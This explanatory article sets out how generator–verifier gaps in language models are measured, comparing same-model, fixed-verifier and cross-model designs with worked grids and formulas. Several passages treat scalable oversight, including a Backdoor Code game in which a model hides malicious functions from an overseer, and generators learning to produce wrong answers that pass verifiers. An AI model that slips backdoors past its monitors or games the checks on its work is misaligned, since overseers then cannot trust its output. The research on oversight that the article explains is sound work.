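# Same-model, fixed-verifier and cross-model designs for measuring generator–verifier gaps

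## Generators, verifiers and the gap between them

A large language model can answer a question, and it can also judge whether someone else's answer is correct. It is seldom equally good at both, and the difference is called the generator–verifier gap. Researchers measure this gap to learn how far models can improve, select or supervise machine-written work, and whether this gets easier or harder as models grow.

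Two published findings on that last point seem to disagree, but both can hold for the same models. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models trained with more compute gain more from checking their own answers, relative to the room they have left to improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that checkers catch mistakes less often when a stronger model wrote the answer. When each model checks itself, a larger model makes subtler mistakes but is also a better checker, and its checking may improve faster than its mistakes become subtle. When the checker stays the same, only the mistakes change. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had already reported, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, that larger models were better at criticising their own answers on most tasks, even though those answers were harder to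 criticise.

### What goes into a measurement

The generator (also called the solver or policy) is the model that produces answers. The verifier (also called the judge or critic) is the model that reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is correct, without seeing an answer key. Experimenters score both against the ground truth, which can be a stored final answer for school mathematics or a program that applies the rules for a Sudoku. For proofs, people have to do the grading. For the *Hard2Verify* benchmark (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 correct solutions out of 72, although more than half of its steps were correct. A laxer rule would have given a different generator accuracy,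 and therefore a different gap.

Studies measure model scale in different ways. Song and colleagues order models by pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on initial training. Zhou and colleagues use accuracy on the task itself, which they estimate from 64 sampled answers per problem. Saunders and colleagues used loss after fine-tuning, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human-written examples, because their five models had learned from different data. Parameter count is the most familiar measure, but models with the same count can differ in ability. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have nine billion parameters each, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. On TBLite, a benchmark of 100 terminal tasks, Tmax-9B succeeded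 on 55.1% of single attempts and Qwen3.5-9B on 42.0%. Measuring scale by accuracy would separate the two models, while measuring it by parameter count would not.

### Why people measure it

One reason the gap matters is self-training, in which a model writes many answers, filters them with its own judgments and trains on those that pass. The filter has to add information that the generator did not already use, or the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a verifier of written proofs and used its scores as the reward for a proof generator. As the generator improved, the remaining flaws in its proofs became harder to find. The team therefore spent more compute on checking, running many independent analyses of each proof and then further checks to confirm that the reported flaws were real. They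 used the resulting labels to train the verifier, and in the last two training rounds these labels replaced human annotation entirely.

How much a model gains from repeated attempts also depends on verification. A model that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt, but that success is of little use if nobody can identify it. On one task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts and then, as verifier, scored 31 of the 32 as successes. The attempt it selected passed 3% of the time, about the same as choosing at random. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, selected the one successful attempt from the same 32 every time.

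The remaining motive is oversight. People train models by judging their outputs, and this breaks down once the outputs are too difficult or too numerous for people to judge. This problem is known as scalable oversight, and Saunders and colleagues proposed that models should help by pointing out flaws. OpenAI now does something similar with software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that shares its underlying model with the code generator it checks. The researchers watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage, but acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists. As a proxy, they use how often a comment leads the author to change the code, which was 46% of the time for changes written entirely by the model and 53% for human-written ones. However, an author may act on a comment that found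 no real bug. In other settings the checker is weaker than the model under review, and people who rely on it need to know what happens as the generator becomes even stronger relative to the checker.

### One verifier, 100 answers

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and a verifier judges each one as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
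| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 54/60, or 90%. The error detection rate, which many papers call the true negative rate (TNR), is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 24/40, or 60%. The false acceptance rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is one minus the error detection rate, here 16/40, or 40%.

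Plain verifier accuracy, 78 right verdicts out of 100 in the example, is a poor substitute for these rates. A verifier that accepted everything would score 60% on this set, and 90% if the generator were right nine times in ten, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the TPR and the error detection rate, removes that advantage. It is 75% in the example and 50% for a verifier that accepts everything. Some real verifiers come close to accepting everything. Among the models that Pandit and colleagues tested, the TPR of the weaker ones approached 100% while their error detection rate approached zero. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six models checking their own answers to questions about medical images accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

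Verification gain measures how much accuracy rises when a user keeps only the answers the verifier accepts. Discarding the 30 rejected answers leaves 70, of which 54 are correct. This raises accuracy from 60% to 77.1%, a gain of 17.1 percentage points. Song and colleagues call this the GV-Gap. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call it verifier gain and interpret it as the improvement a user approaches by resampling until the verifier accepts an answer, with no limit on the number of tries. The section on scores and samples explains how the gain depends on the generator's accuracy.

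A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, however good its verifier. Relative gain accounts for this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example, that is 17.1/40, or 43%. Song and colleagues compute this ratio for each problem and then average the ratios, which can give a different figure from dividing the average gain by the average room for improvement.

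To calculate selection shortfall, we also need to know which answers belong to the same problem. Suppose the 100 answers are five attempts at each of 20 problems, with at least one correct attempt on 18 of them. The verifier now scores every attempt, and its top-scored attempt is correct on 15 problems, or 75%. A perfect verifier would have selected a correct attempt on 18 problems, or 90%, so the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

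Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, where they write it as Pass@K (the share of problems with a correct answer among K samples) minus the success rate of the selection method. They drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. On average, 91.9% of questions had a correct answer among the 100. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%, so selecting the most common answer left a gap of 19.7 points.

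Their method, Weaver, combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are language models prompted as judges, and others are reward models, which learn to output a quality score. Weaver turns the scores into votes to accept or reject, drops the least useful verifiers, estimates the accuracy of the rest from the pattern of their agreements, and weights their votes accordingly. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions. Weaver raised success to 87.7% and reduced the shortfall to 4.2 points. An unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models reached only 69.1%, so pooling verifiers without regard to their quality gave almost no improvement.

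### Two opposite uses of the word "gap"

Both verification gain and selection shortfall appear in the literature as the "generation–verification gap". They move in opposite directions. Replace the verifier in the example with a better one, and leave the 100 answers alone:

| | Original verifier | Better verifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy after filtering | 77.1% | 87.1% |
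| Verification gain | 17.1 points | 27.1 points |
| Relative gain | 43% | 68% |
| Problems with a correct top choice | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Selection shortfall | 15 points | 5 points |

This explains why Shao and colleagues tried to maintain the gap while Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to shrink it, although both teams wanted better verification.

If the gain comes from selecting one answer per problem, rather than from filtering a pool, the two quantities are tied together exactly. Write A for the generator's accuracy on a single attempt, S for accuracy after selection and C for Pass@K. Then

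(S − A) + (C − S) = C − A.

The right-hand side does not involve the verifier, so each point of gain reduces the shortfall by one point. For example, Suvarna and colleagues drew 32 attempts per TBLite task from Qwen3.5-9B, for which A was 42.0% and C was 85.0%, and had three models choose among them. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54.2%, a gain of 12.2 points and a shortfall of 30.8. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, a gain of 22.6 and a shortfall of 20.4. Each pair adds up to 43.0. The third model, Tmax-9B, reached 55.4%.

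The shortfall also depends on how many samples the experimenter draws per problem. With one sample there is nothing to choose between, so every verifier has a shortfall of zero. With more samples C goes up, and the shortfall can widen even if the verifier gets no worse.

Some authors use "gap" in a third sense, to mean a direct comparison of a model's accuracy at generation and verification. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that the term covers several distinct phenomena, and ask whether a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France before it can name the capital unaided. In the running example, this comparison would set 75% balanced accuracy against 60% generation accuracy. However, a verifier that guesses at random scores 50%, while a generator that guesses at an open question scores near zero, so the raw difference can be large even when the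 verifier knows nothing. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a verifier that always returns the more common verdict. They also note that the choice of wrong answers matters, since "London" is harder to reject than "Banana".

### The grid

Every score so far describes one verifier and one generator. A study of scale needs several of each, and its results can be shown in a grid with one row per verifier and one column per generator. Suvarna and colleagues ran a small study of this kind on TBLite. Each cell below gives (S − A)/(C − A), the share of the improvement from random to perfect choice that the row's model achieved when it selected among 32 attempts by the column's model.

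| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Tmax-9B | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 72% | 74% |

In a same-model design, each model verifies its own answers. The results are the diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right: 28%, 23% and 74%. Both the generator and the verifier change from one entry to the next. OpenAI's code reviewer is also a same-model case, since one underlying model both generates and verifies.

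A fixed-verifier design uses the same checker on answers from generators of increasing strength. The figures are 53%, 72% and 74% with GLM-5.2 as the checker, and 28%, 22% and 31% with Qwen3.5-9B.

In a fixed-answer design, verifiers of increasing strength judge the same set of answers, which corresponds to reading down one column. The values in the first column are 28%, 31% and 53%. Most verification benchmarks take this form because their makers can grade the answers once and then test any number of verifiers on them. *Hard2Verify*, for example, tests 29 verifiers on 200 solutions. The solutions come from three generators, so its main results combine three columns.

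A cross-model design fills in all or much of the grid. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers, for 225 pairings. Jin and colleagues had six models judge one another's answers, but only the wrong ones, so their grid yields false acceptance rates but no TPR. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and sorted the pairings by how closely the two models are related. Self-verification is the diagonal. Intra-family verification, in which a model checks its relatives of other sizes, fills blocks beside the diagonal if the models are ordered by family. Cross-family verification fills the rest.

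In their published grids, Zhou and colleagues put verifiers in rows, as here, while Song and colleagues and Suvarna and colleagues put generators in rows. Readers therefore need to transpose one grid when comparing Zhou and colleagues' results with either of the others.

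## What each design estimates

A row, a column and the diagonal of the same grid can show three different trends in the error detection rate. We can write this rate as a function A(g, v), where g is the generator's scale and v is the verifier's. For example, A(1, 2) is the share of wrong answers from a generator of scale 1 that a verifier of scale 2 rejects. This notation is separate from the plain A used above for a generator's accuracy. The experimenter has to measure scale the same way for generators and verifiers.

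An experiment's estimand is the exact quantity it estimates, as distinct from the question that prompted it. A fixed-verifier design estimates the generator slope, which is how A changes with g when v is fixed. This slope is usually negative. A fixed-answer design estimates the verifier slope, which is how A changes with v when g is fixed. This slope is usually positive. In a same-model design, g and v both equal the model's scale, s, so the design estimates how A(s, s) changes with s. That change includes both slopes, which Saunders and colleagues described as two competing trends.

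The own-error effect can also contribute. This is the extra tendency of a model to accept a wrong answer because it produced that answer, and it lowers the cells on the diagonal but no others. Write E(s) for the number of percentage points by which it lowers the detection rate of a model of scale s. Then

change in A(s, s) = verifier slope + generator slope − growth in E(s).

E(s) affects the trend in self-checking only if it grows with scale. If every model's detection rate is ten percentage points lower for its own errors than for comparable errors by other models, self-checking is worse at every scale, but its trend is unchanged. Lu and colleagues give some reason to expect growth. They found that models better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or closely related models, but slightly fewer of those from other model families.

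### A three-by-three example

Suppose there are three models, of scale 0, 1 and 2, with no own-error effect, and that

A(g, v) = 0.60 + 0.15v − 0.15g.

Each step up in the verifier adds 15 percentage points, and each step up in the generator removes 15.

| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| v = 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| v = 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

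The three designs would give different but correct results from the same nine detection rates. A fixed-verifier study with the middle verifier would find that detection falls from 0.75 to 0.45 as generators improve. A fixed-answer study of the middle generator's mistakes would find that detection rises from 0.45 to 0.75 as verifiers improve. A same-model study would find no trend, because every model detects its own errors at a rate of 0.60.

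The flat diagonal is easier to understand if we replace model 0 with model 1 in two steps. Upgrading only the generator lowers the detection rate from 0.60 to 0.45, because the new generator makes subtler errors. Upgrading the verifier as well brings the rate back to 0.60.

Subtracting 0.05s from each diagonal cell adds an own-error effect that grows with scale. Self-checking now falls from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.50 as scale increases, while the other six cells keep their earlier values. The two slopes still cancel exactly, so the whole decline comes from models' growing leniency towards their own work. Someone who had only the diagonal might instead conclude that checking ability had failed to keep pace with the subtlety of the errors.

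An own-error effect can also distort a fixed-verifier study if the verifier is one of the generators. In the example, the effect changes the strongest verifier's row from 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 to 0.90, 0.75, 0.50. The last drop is steeper only because the verifier is judging its own answers. Leaving out that cell solves the problem, although results from Lu and colleagues suggest that answers from models closely related to the verifier may also need separate treatment.

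### Why the diagonal alone is not enough

To see what other trends are possible, let each step in the verifier add b points and each step in the generator remove c points. Without an own-error effect, the diagonal is 0.60 + (b − c)s, which rises when b is larger than c and falls when b is smaller. If either slope changes with scale, the diagonal can also change direction.

| b | c | Each model checks itself | Middle verifier, stronger generators | Middle generator, stronger verifiers |
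|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 |
| 0.25, then 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.75 |

In all five cases the fixed verifier does worse as generators improve, and stronger verifiers do better on the same answers. Only the same-model trend changes direction. Same-model verification can therefore improve while a fixed verifier gets steadily worse.

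The top two cases have the same diagonal, although the slopes in one are three times as steep as in the other. Many other grids also have this diagonal. Adding k(v − g) to every cell, for any number k, raises both b and c by k. On the diagonal v − g is zero, so no same-model result changes. Testing more models or drawing more samples would not distinguish these grids, because the experimenter would only measure the same diagonal more precisely.

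Social scientists face a similar problem when they try to separate the effects of age, survey year (period) and birth year (cohort), because birth year is always survey year minus age. Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman (2025) explain in *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* that one can raise the age and cohort slopes by any amount, lower the period slope by the same amount, and fit the data just as well. In one of their artificial datasets, the three slopes cancelled and the data showed no variation, much like the flat diagonal above. They compared three statistical methods that use extra assumptions to choose among the possible solutions, and concluded that no single method suits every case.

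Same-model studies can separate less than this comparison suggests. Age-period-cohort researchers have a full table of ages and periods, so they can at least separate the curved parts of the three effects. A same-model study provides only one line through the grid of generators and verifiers, so a bend in that line could come from the verifier slope, the generator slope or the own-error effect.

The remedy is simpler, because experimenters can run the missing pairings. If the surface is a plane and there is no own-error effect, one off-diagonal cell is enough. In the original grid, experimenters can infer from A(0, 1) = 0.75 that b is 0.15, and then from the flat diagonal that c is also 0.15. If there may be an own-error effect, they must estimate both slopes from off-diagonal cells alone. The effect is then whatever those slopes do not explain on the diagonal.

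Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated ability on each side separately for a related problem. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an adversary, and gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as adversary. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, the expected result depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. They then plotted both ratings against a measure of general ability.

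Which slope was steeper depended on the game. In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the villagers' rose faster. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that argue opposite sides. On the TruthfulQA question set, the judges' rating rose while the debaters' stayed level. If the same model played every role, oversight would improve with scale in both games. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer looks for it. The adversary's rating rose more steeply, so same-model oversight would get worse with scale.

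The Backdoor Code result also depends on what counts as success. Stronger adversaries won more often because they were more likely to write a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker adversaries. An error detection rate calculated only on working backdoors would therefore have shown little or no generator slope.

Engels and colleagues model a rating as flat until general ability reaches the minimum the task requires, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once further ability brings no benefit. If overseers improve faster at first but reach their ceiling while adversaries are still improving, the same-model trend rises and then falls, as in the last case in the table.

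### When the slopes depend on each other

So far, a better verifier has added the same number of points whichever generator it checked. Two axes interact when the slope along one depends on the level of the other. To create an interaction, subtract 0.05 × g × v from each cell of the original grid:

| Verifier ↓ / Generator → | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
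| v = 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| v = 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The weakest verifier's score falls by 30 points between the weakest generator and the strongest, while the strongest verifier's falls by 50, so a study of either verifier would give the wrong slope for the other. Replacing the weakest verifier with the strongest adds 30 points on the weakest generator's errors but only 10 on the strongest generator's. A benchmark built from a weak generator's answers would therefore exaggerate how much a better verifier helps with a strong generator.

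When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, GPT-4o's lead in error detection rate shrank as the generator got stronger. On natural-language reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-7B even caught more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, though both caught fewer than half. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because it accepted more of the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have been more inclined to reject answers in general, rather than better at telling right from wrong.

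Some interactions depend on the units. In the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used, an overseer with rating G beats an adversary with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Suppose an overseer gains 200 rating points. Its chance of beating an adversary that used to be its equal rises from 50% to 76%. Against an adversary rated 200 points below the overseer's original rating, its chance rises from 76% to 91%. The same improvement adds 26 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, although there is no interaction on the rating scale. Likewise, a difference that narrows in percentage points may not narrow on another scale, especially if the rates are close to 0 or 100%. A reversal is more robust, because changing the scale cannot change which of two detection rates is higher.

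Interaction also makes it harder to explain a same-model trend. In the grid above, self-checking falls by 15 points between model 1 and model 2. If we upgrade the generator first, we lose 20 points and then regain 5 from the verifier. If we upgrade the verifier first, we gain 10 points and then lose 25. The total is the same, but how much each upgrade contributes depends on the order.

An unnoticed interaction can look like an own-error effect. Suppose a researcher measures only the top row and left column of this grid and assumes there is no interaction. The researcher would predict that the strongest model catches 0.30 + 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.60 of its own errors. The true figure is 0.40, and the 20-point shortfall looks like an own-error effect, although the grid contains none. The researcher could find the mistake by also measuring A(2, 1) and A(1, 2), which are each 10 points lower than the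 same method predicts even though neither involves a model judging itself.

Generalising from one verifier is risky for questions about prompting as well as scale. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that changes in the prompt affected judges differently. The average effect of the prompting strategy accounted for 1.2% of the variation in scores, while differences in its effect between judges accounted for 5.6%, so testing the strategies on one judge would have been a poor guide to their effect on the others.

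Some results carry over from one generator to another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test of seven judges on 200 items, each with a correct answer and a deliberately flawed one written by GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new flawed answers with the same types of error, while the questions and correct answers were left unchanged. Every judge did worse on the new set, and scores changed by 17.8 points on average, although GPT-4o rated the two sets as about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges largely stayed the same. A fixed-answer benchmark may therefore rank verifiers fairly well without accurately predicting how many errors each will catch in another generator's work.

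### A changing mix of errors

A generator slope can have more than one cause. For example, a verifier might catch 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of flawed arguments, whichever model makes them. If slips account for 75% of the weakest generator's errors, 50% of the middle one's and 25% of the strongest one's, the verifier's overall detection rates are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, the same as the middle row of the original grid. Detection falls because a smaller share of the stronger generators' errors are slips, even though neither type of error has become harder to catch.

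Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how misleading this can be when a verifier checks only part of a task. In one example, they use a verifier that checks whether answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are in the required format. They score this verifier against success on the whole task using AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

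Let q be the share of failures that are in the right format. A perfect format checker cannot distinguish these failures from successes, so its AUC is 1 − q/2. As training taught the generator the format, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 and the checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than chance. A team that saw only this score might retrain a verifier that has nothing wrong with it. In another domain, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a verifier on overall success made it worse at its own part of the task in every paired comparison.

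When the values in a row fall, a general verifier is missing a larger share of the wrong answers, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on it. But the fall is not evidence that the verifier has deteriorated, and it does not show whether individual errors have become harder to catch.

### Which design for which question

| Question | Design | Result in the original grid |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model improve itself? | Same-model | Level at 0.60 |
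| Can today's checker keep up with tomorrow's generator? | Fixed-verifier | Falls by 0.15 per step |
| Does a better checker help? | Fixed-answer | Rises by 0.15 per step |
| Why does the gap move? | Cross-model | Two equal and opposite slopes |

When a model trains on answers that it has checked itself, any leniency towards its own errors affects the result. Same-model measurements, on the diagonal, include that leniency, so they are the right ones to use for predicting self-improvement. Verification gain depends not only on the detection rate but also on the TPR and the generator's accuracy, which can itself create a trend in the gain. Predicting self-improvement from a fixed-verifier study requires assuming that a new model is no better at checking than the old one. Using a verification benchmark instead requires assuming that the model's own errors are as easy to catch as those in the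 benchmark, and that the model is no more lenient towards them.

An organisation that keeps the same checker while generators improve needs the fixed-verifier trend. The same-model trend would be a valid substitute only if the verifier slope and the growth in the own-error effect cancelled out, for instance if larger models were no better at checking than smaller ones and the own-error effect did not grow. A single benchmark score would be enough only if detection did not depend on the generator.

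The single-score assumption is common in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, notes that almost all of the error rates it collects come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas the outputs a verifier checks during training keep changing. Tests on fixed sets may understate how often a generator learns to produce wrong answers that pass, although researchers have not measured this directly during training. Even a fixed-verifier study requires some extrapolation to future generators, which lie beyond the last column of the grid. If a future generator has trained against this particular verifier, its errors may differ from those of an equally strong generator that has not.

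A buyer choosing between two checkers needs the fixed-answer comparison, preferably on answers from the generator that the checker will review. Using the same-model trend instead assumes that stronger generators' errors are no harder to catch and that the own-error effect does not grow. In the original grid, that trend is flat, so the buyer would conclude that better checkers are not worth having, even though each step up catches 15 more of every 100 wrong answers. A fixed-verifier study cannot compare checkers because its verifier never changes.

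Explaining why the gap changes requires a cross-model design, which is why Song and colleagues added one to their same-model study. Without such a grid, anyone who attributes a rise along the diagonal to better checking has to assume that the generator slope and the own-error effect stayed the same or changed too little to matter. One row and one column would separate the generator and verifier slopes only if the generator and verifier effects don't interact. Even a complete grid cannot show whether a stronger generator's errors are subtler or just of a different kind. That requires sorting the errors by type and measuring the detection rate for each.

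## How the choice of score and sample creates trends

Most scores depend on how often the generator is right as well as on how well the verifier judges. Scores can therefore rise or fall along a row or diagonal even if the verifier accepts the same share of correct answers, and the same share of wrong ones, in every cell.

### Gain and relative gain with an unchanging verifier

Write p for the generator's accuracy, T for the verifier's TPR and F for its FPR. Of all the answers, a share pT is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and accepted. Accuracy after filtering, also called precision, is therefore

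precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Subtracting p gives the verification gain, and dividing the gain by 1 − p gives the relative gain:

gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

relative gain = p(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them, and the generator improves.

| Generator accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Gain | Relative gain |
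|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 6.7 points | 7% |
| 0.5 | 64.3% | 14.3 points | 29% |
| 0.9 | 94.2% | 4.2 points | 42% |

Plotting the gain would make verification appear to help most in the middle of the range, while plotting the relative gain would make it appear to help more and more. Both trends follow arithmetically from the definitions, since the verifier never changes.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F, which is 1.8 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1.8 to 9, even odds become 1.8 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 16.2 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the same factor changes the percentage much more near 50% than near 0 or 100%.

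Relative gain rises with p whenever T exceeds F and F is above zero, from near zero toward 1 − F/T, which is 44% in the example. The gain itself peaks at p = √F/(√T + √F), which is 0.43 here and would be 0.25 if the verifier accepted only 10% of wrong answers. This peak is below 50% accuracy for any better-than-chance verifier. A study may therefore find the largest gains with weak or middling generators even if their errors are no easier to detect.

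The two scores can move in opposite directions as model size increases. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models give yes-or-no verdicts on their own answers to GSM8K. From the 7B model to the 72B model, the gain fell from 4.1 to 3.6 points, but the relative gain rose from 14% to 22%.

When the generator rarely solves a problem, most accepted answers can be wrong even if the verifier is good. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and only 5% of wrong ones. If the generator solves the problem half the time, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, 83% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship and reports a matching pattern in mathematical reasoning, where human experts who regraded accepted answers found a higher share of false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

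### Choosing between two answers

Many systems select an answer instead of filtering a pool. Suppose the generator writes two independent answers to a problem. The system submits the one that the verifier accepts, and tosses a coin if the verifier accepts both or neither. The verifier can help only if exactly one answer is correct, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The system then picks the correct answer with probability (1 + T − F)/2, compared with 1/2 for a coin toss, so

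gain = p(1 − p)(T − F).

The verifier in the example gains 3.6, 10 and 3.6 points at accuracies of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Its relative gain, p(T − F), is 4%, 20% and 36%. Selection shortfall rises from 5.4 points to 15, then falls back to 5.4.

The gain divided by the difference between Pass@2 and p does not change with accuracy. That difference is p(1 − p), so the ratio is always T − F, or 0.4. Suvarna and colleagues reported the same ratio, (S − A)/(C − A), in their grid, but they drew 32 attempts per task, and the ratio is independent of accuracy only with two. As the number of samples grows, success with an accept-or-reject verifier approaches the verifier's precision, and Pass@K approaches 100%. The ratio then approaches the relative gain, which rises with p. Some of the difference between columns in that grid could therefore reflect the generators' accuracy.

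### Where the formulas stop applying

The filtering formula assumes that the system can keep sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Iyengar (2026) gives the version for N attempts in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. If the verifier accepts a share s of answers, the success rate is the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, because a problem with no accepted answer counts as a failure. With a single attempt, the success rate is pT, so the example verifier would lower accuracy by 1, 5 and 9 points at the three generator accuracies. Other studies do not automatically count problems with no accepted answer as failures. Zhou and colleagues use the generator's accuracy if the verifier rejects everything, and Lu and colleagues, in their resampling test, keep the last of ten attempts.

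Quantile filters, which keep a fixed share of the answers to each problem, break the assumption that T and F are constant. Suppose a verifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and the filter keeps the top 20%. If the generator is right 10% of the time, correct answers fill only half the quota and wrong answers fill the rest, so F is 11%. If the generator is right 90% of the time, all the kept answers are correct, but T is only 22% because the filter discards most of the correct ones. The formulas still hold with these values, but T and F depend on the size of the quota as well as on the verifier.

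When a verifier grades answers from 1 to 10, the formulas apply if a fixed cut-off turns the scores into verdicts, but not if the system submits the answer with the highest score. Iyengar shows that in the latter case, success approaches the precision within the top score band as the number of samples grows, so the result depends on how often wrong answers get top marks. Ties for the top score can be common. In the score distributions that Song and colleagues plotted, every model's most frequent score was 10.

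A cut-off can also create a trend. If a stronger generator's answers get higher scores, whether right or wrong, more of its wrong answers will pass even if the verifier still ranks right above wrong just as reliably. Iyengar confirmed that the FPR rose with the generator's accuracy on three programming benchmarks. For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar attributes the rise to how the cut-off is calibrated.

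Errors are larger when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the rest, and the verifier still has T = 0.9 and F = 0.5 on both. Overall accuracy is 50%, so the formula predicts a gain of 14.3 points. But the actual gain is 4.2 points on the easier half and 6.7 on the harder half, an average of 5.4. The relative gain is 29% by the formula, 25% if we average the ratios for the two halves, and 11% if we divide the average gain by the average room for improvement.

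Real problem sets can be about this uneven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the measured solve rates that the figure is 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

This affects how to interpret verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues calculate from precision over a whole dataset. A user who resamples on every problem approaches the average of the problems' separate precisions. In the uneven example, that average is 55.4%, while pooling all the accepted answers gives 64.3%. Pooling gives easy problems more weight because more of their answers pass. Lu and colleagues found that their measure correlates with the improvement from resampling, but a measure can rank pairs of models well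 and still overstate the benefit.

Pooling can even give a high gain to a verifier that can't choose between two answers to the same problem. Suppose a verifier recognises which problems are easy, accepts every answer to those and rejects every answer to the others. In the uneven example, its T would be 90%, its F 10% and its pooled gain 40 points. A milder version of this occurs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Iyengar found that the verifier's AUC was 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within a task, and that its average score for a task had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the generator solved that task. Saunders and colleagues compared answers to the same question partly to avoid giving verifiers credit for recognising easy questions.

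More detailed models let the rates vary. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) divides tasks into easy and hard ones with different solve rates but keeps T and F the same for both. Iyengar's model allows T and F to differ from task to task. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false acceptance rate as a property of each wrong answer. An F of 50% could mean that the verifier accepts every wrong answer half the time, or that it always accepts half of them. Iyengar's data from MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, partly fit the second pattern, since a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Because each generator has its own mix of such errors, the *Cascades* paper concludes that researchers must measure the rate on the generator's own mistakes, not on synthetic ones or another model's.

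### Raw accuracy and its repairs
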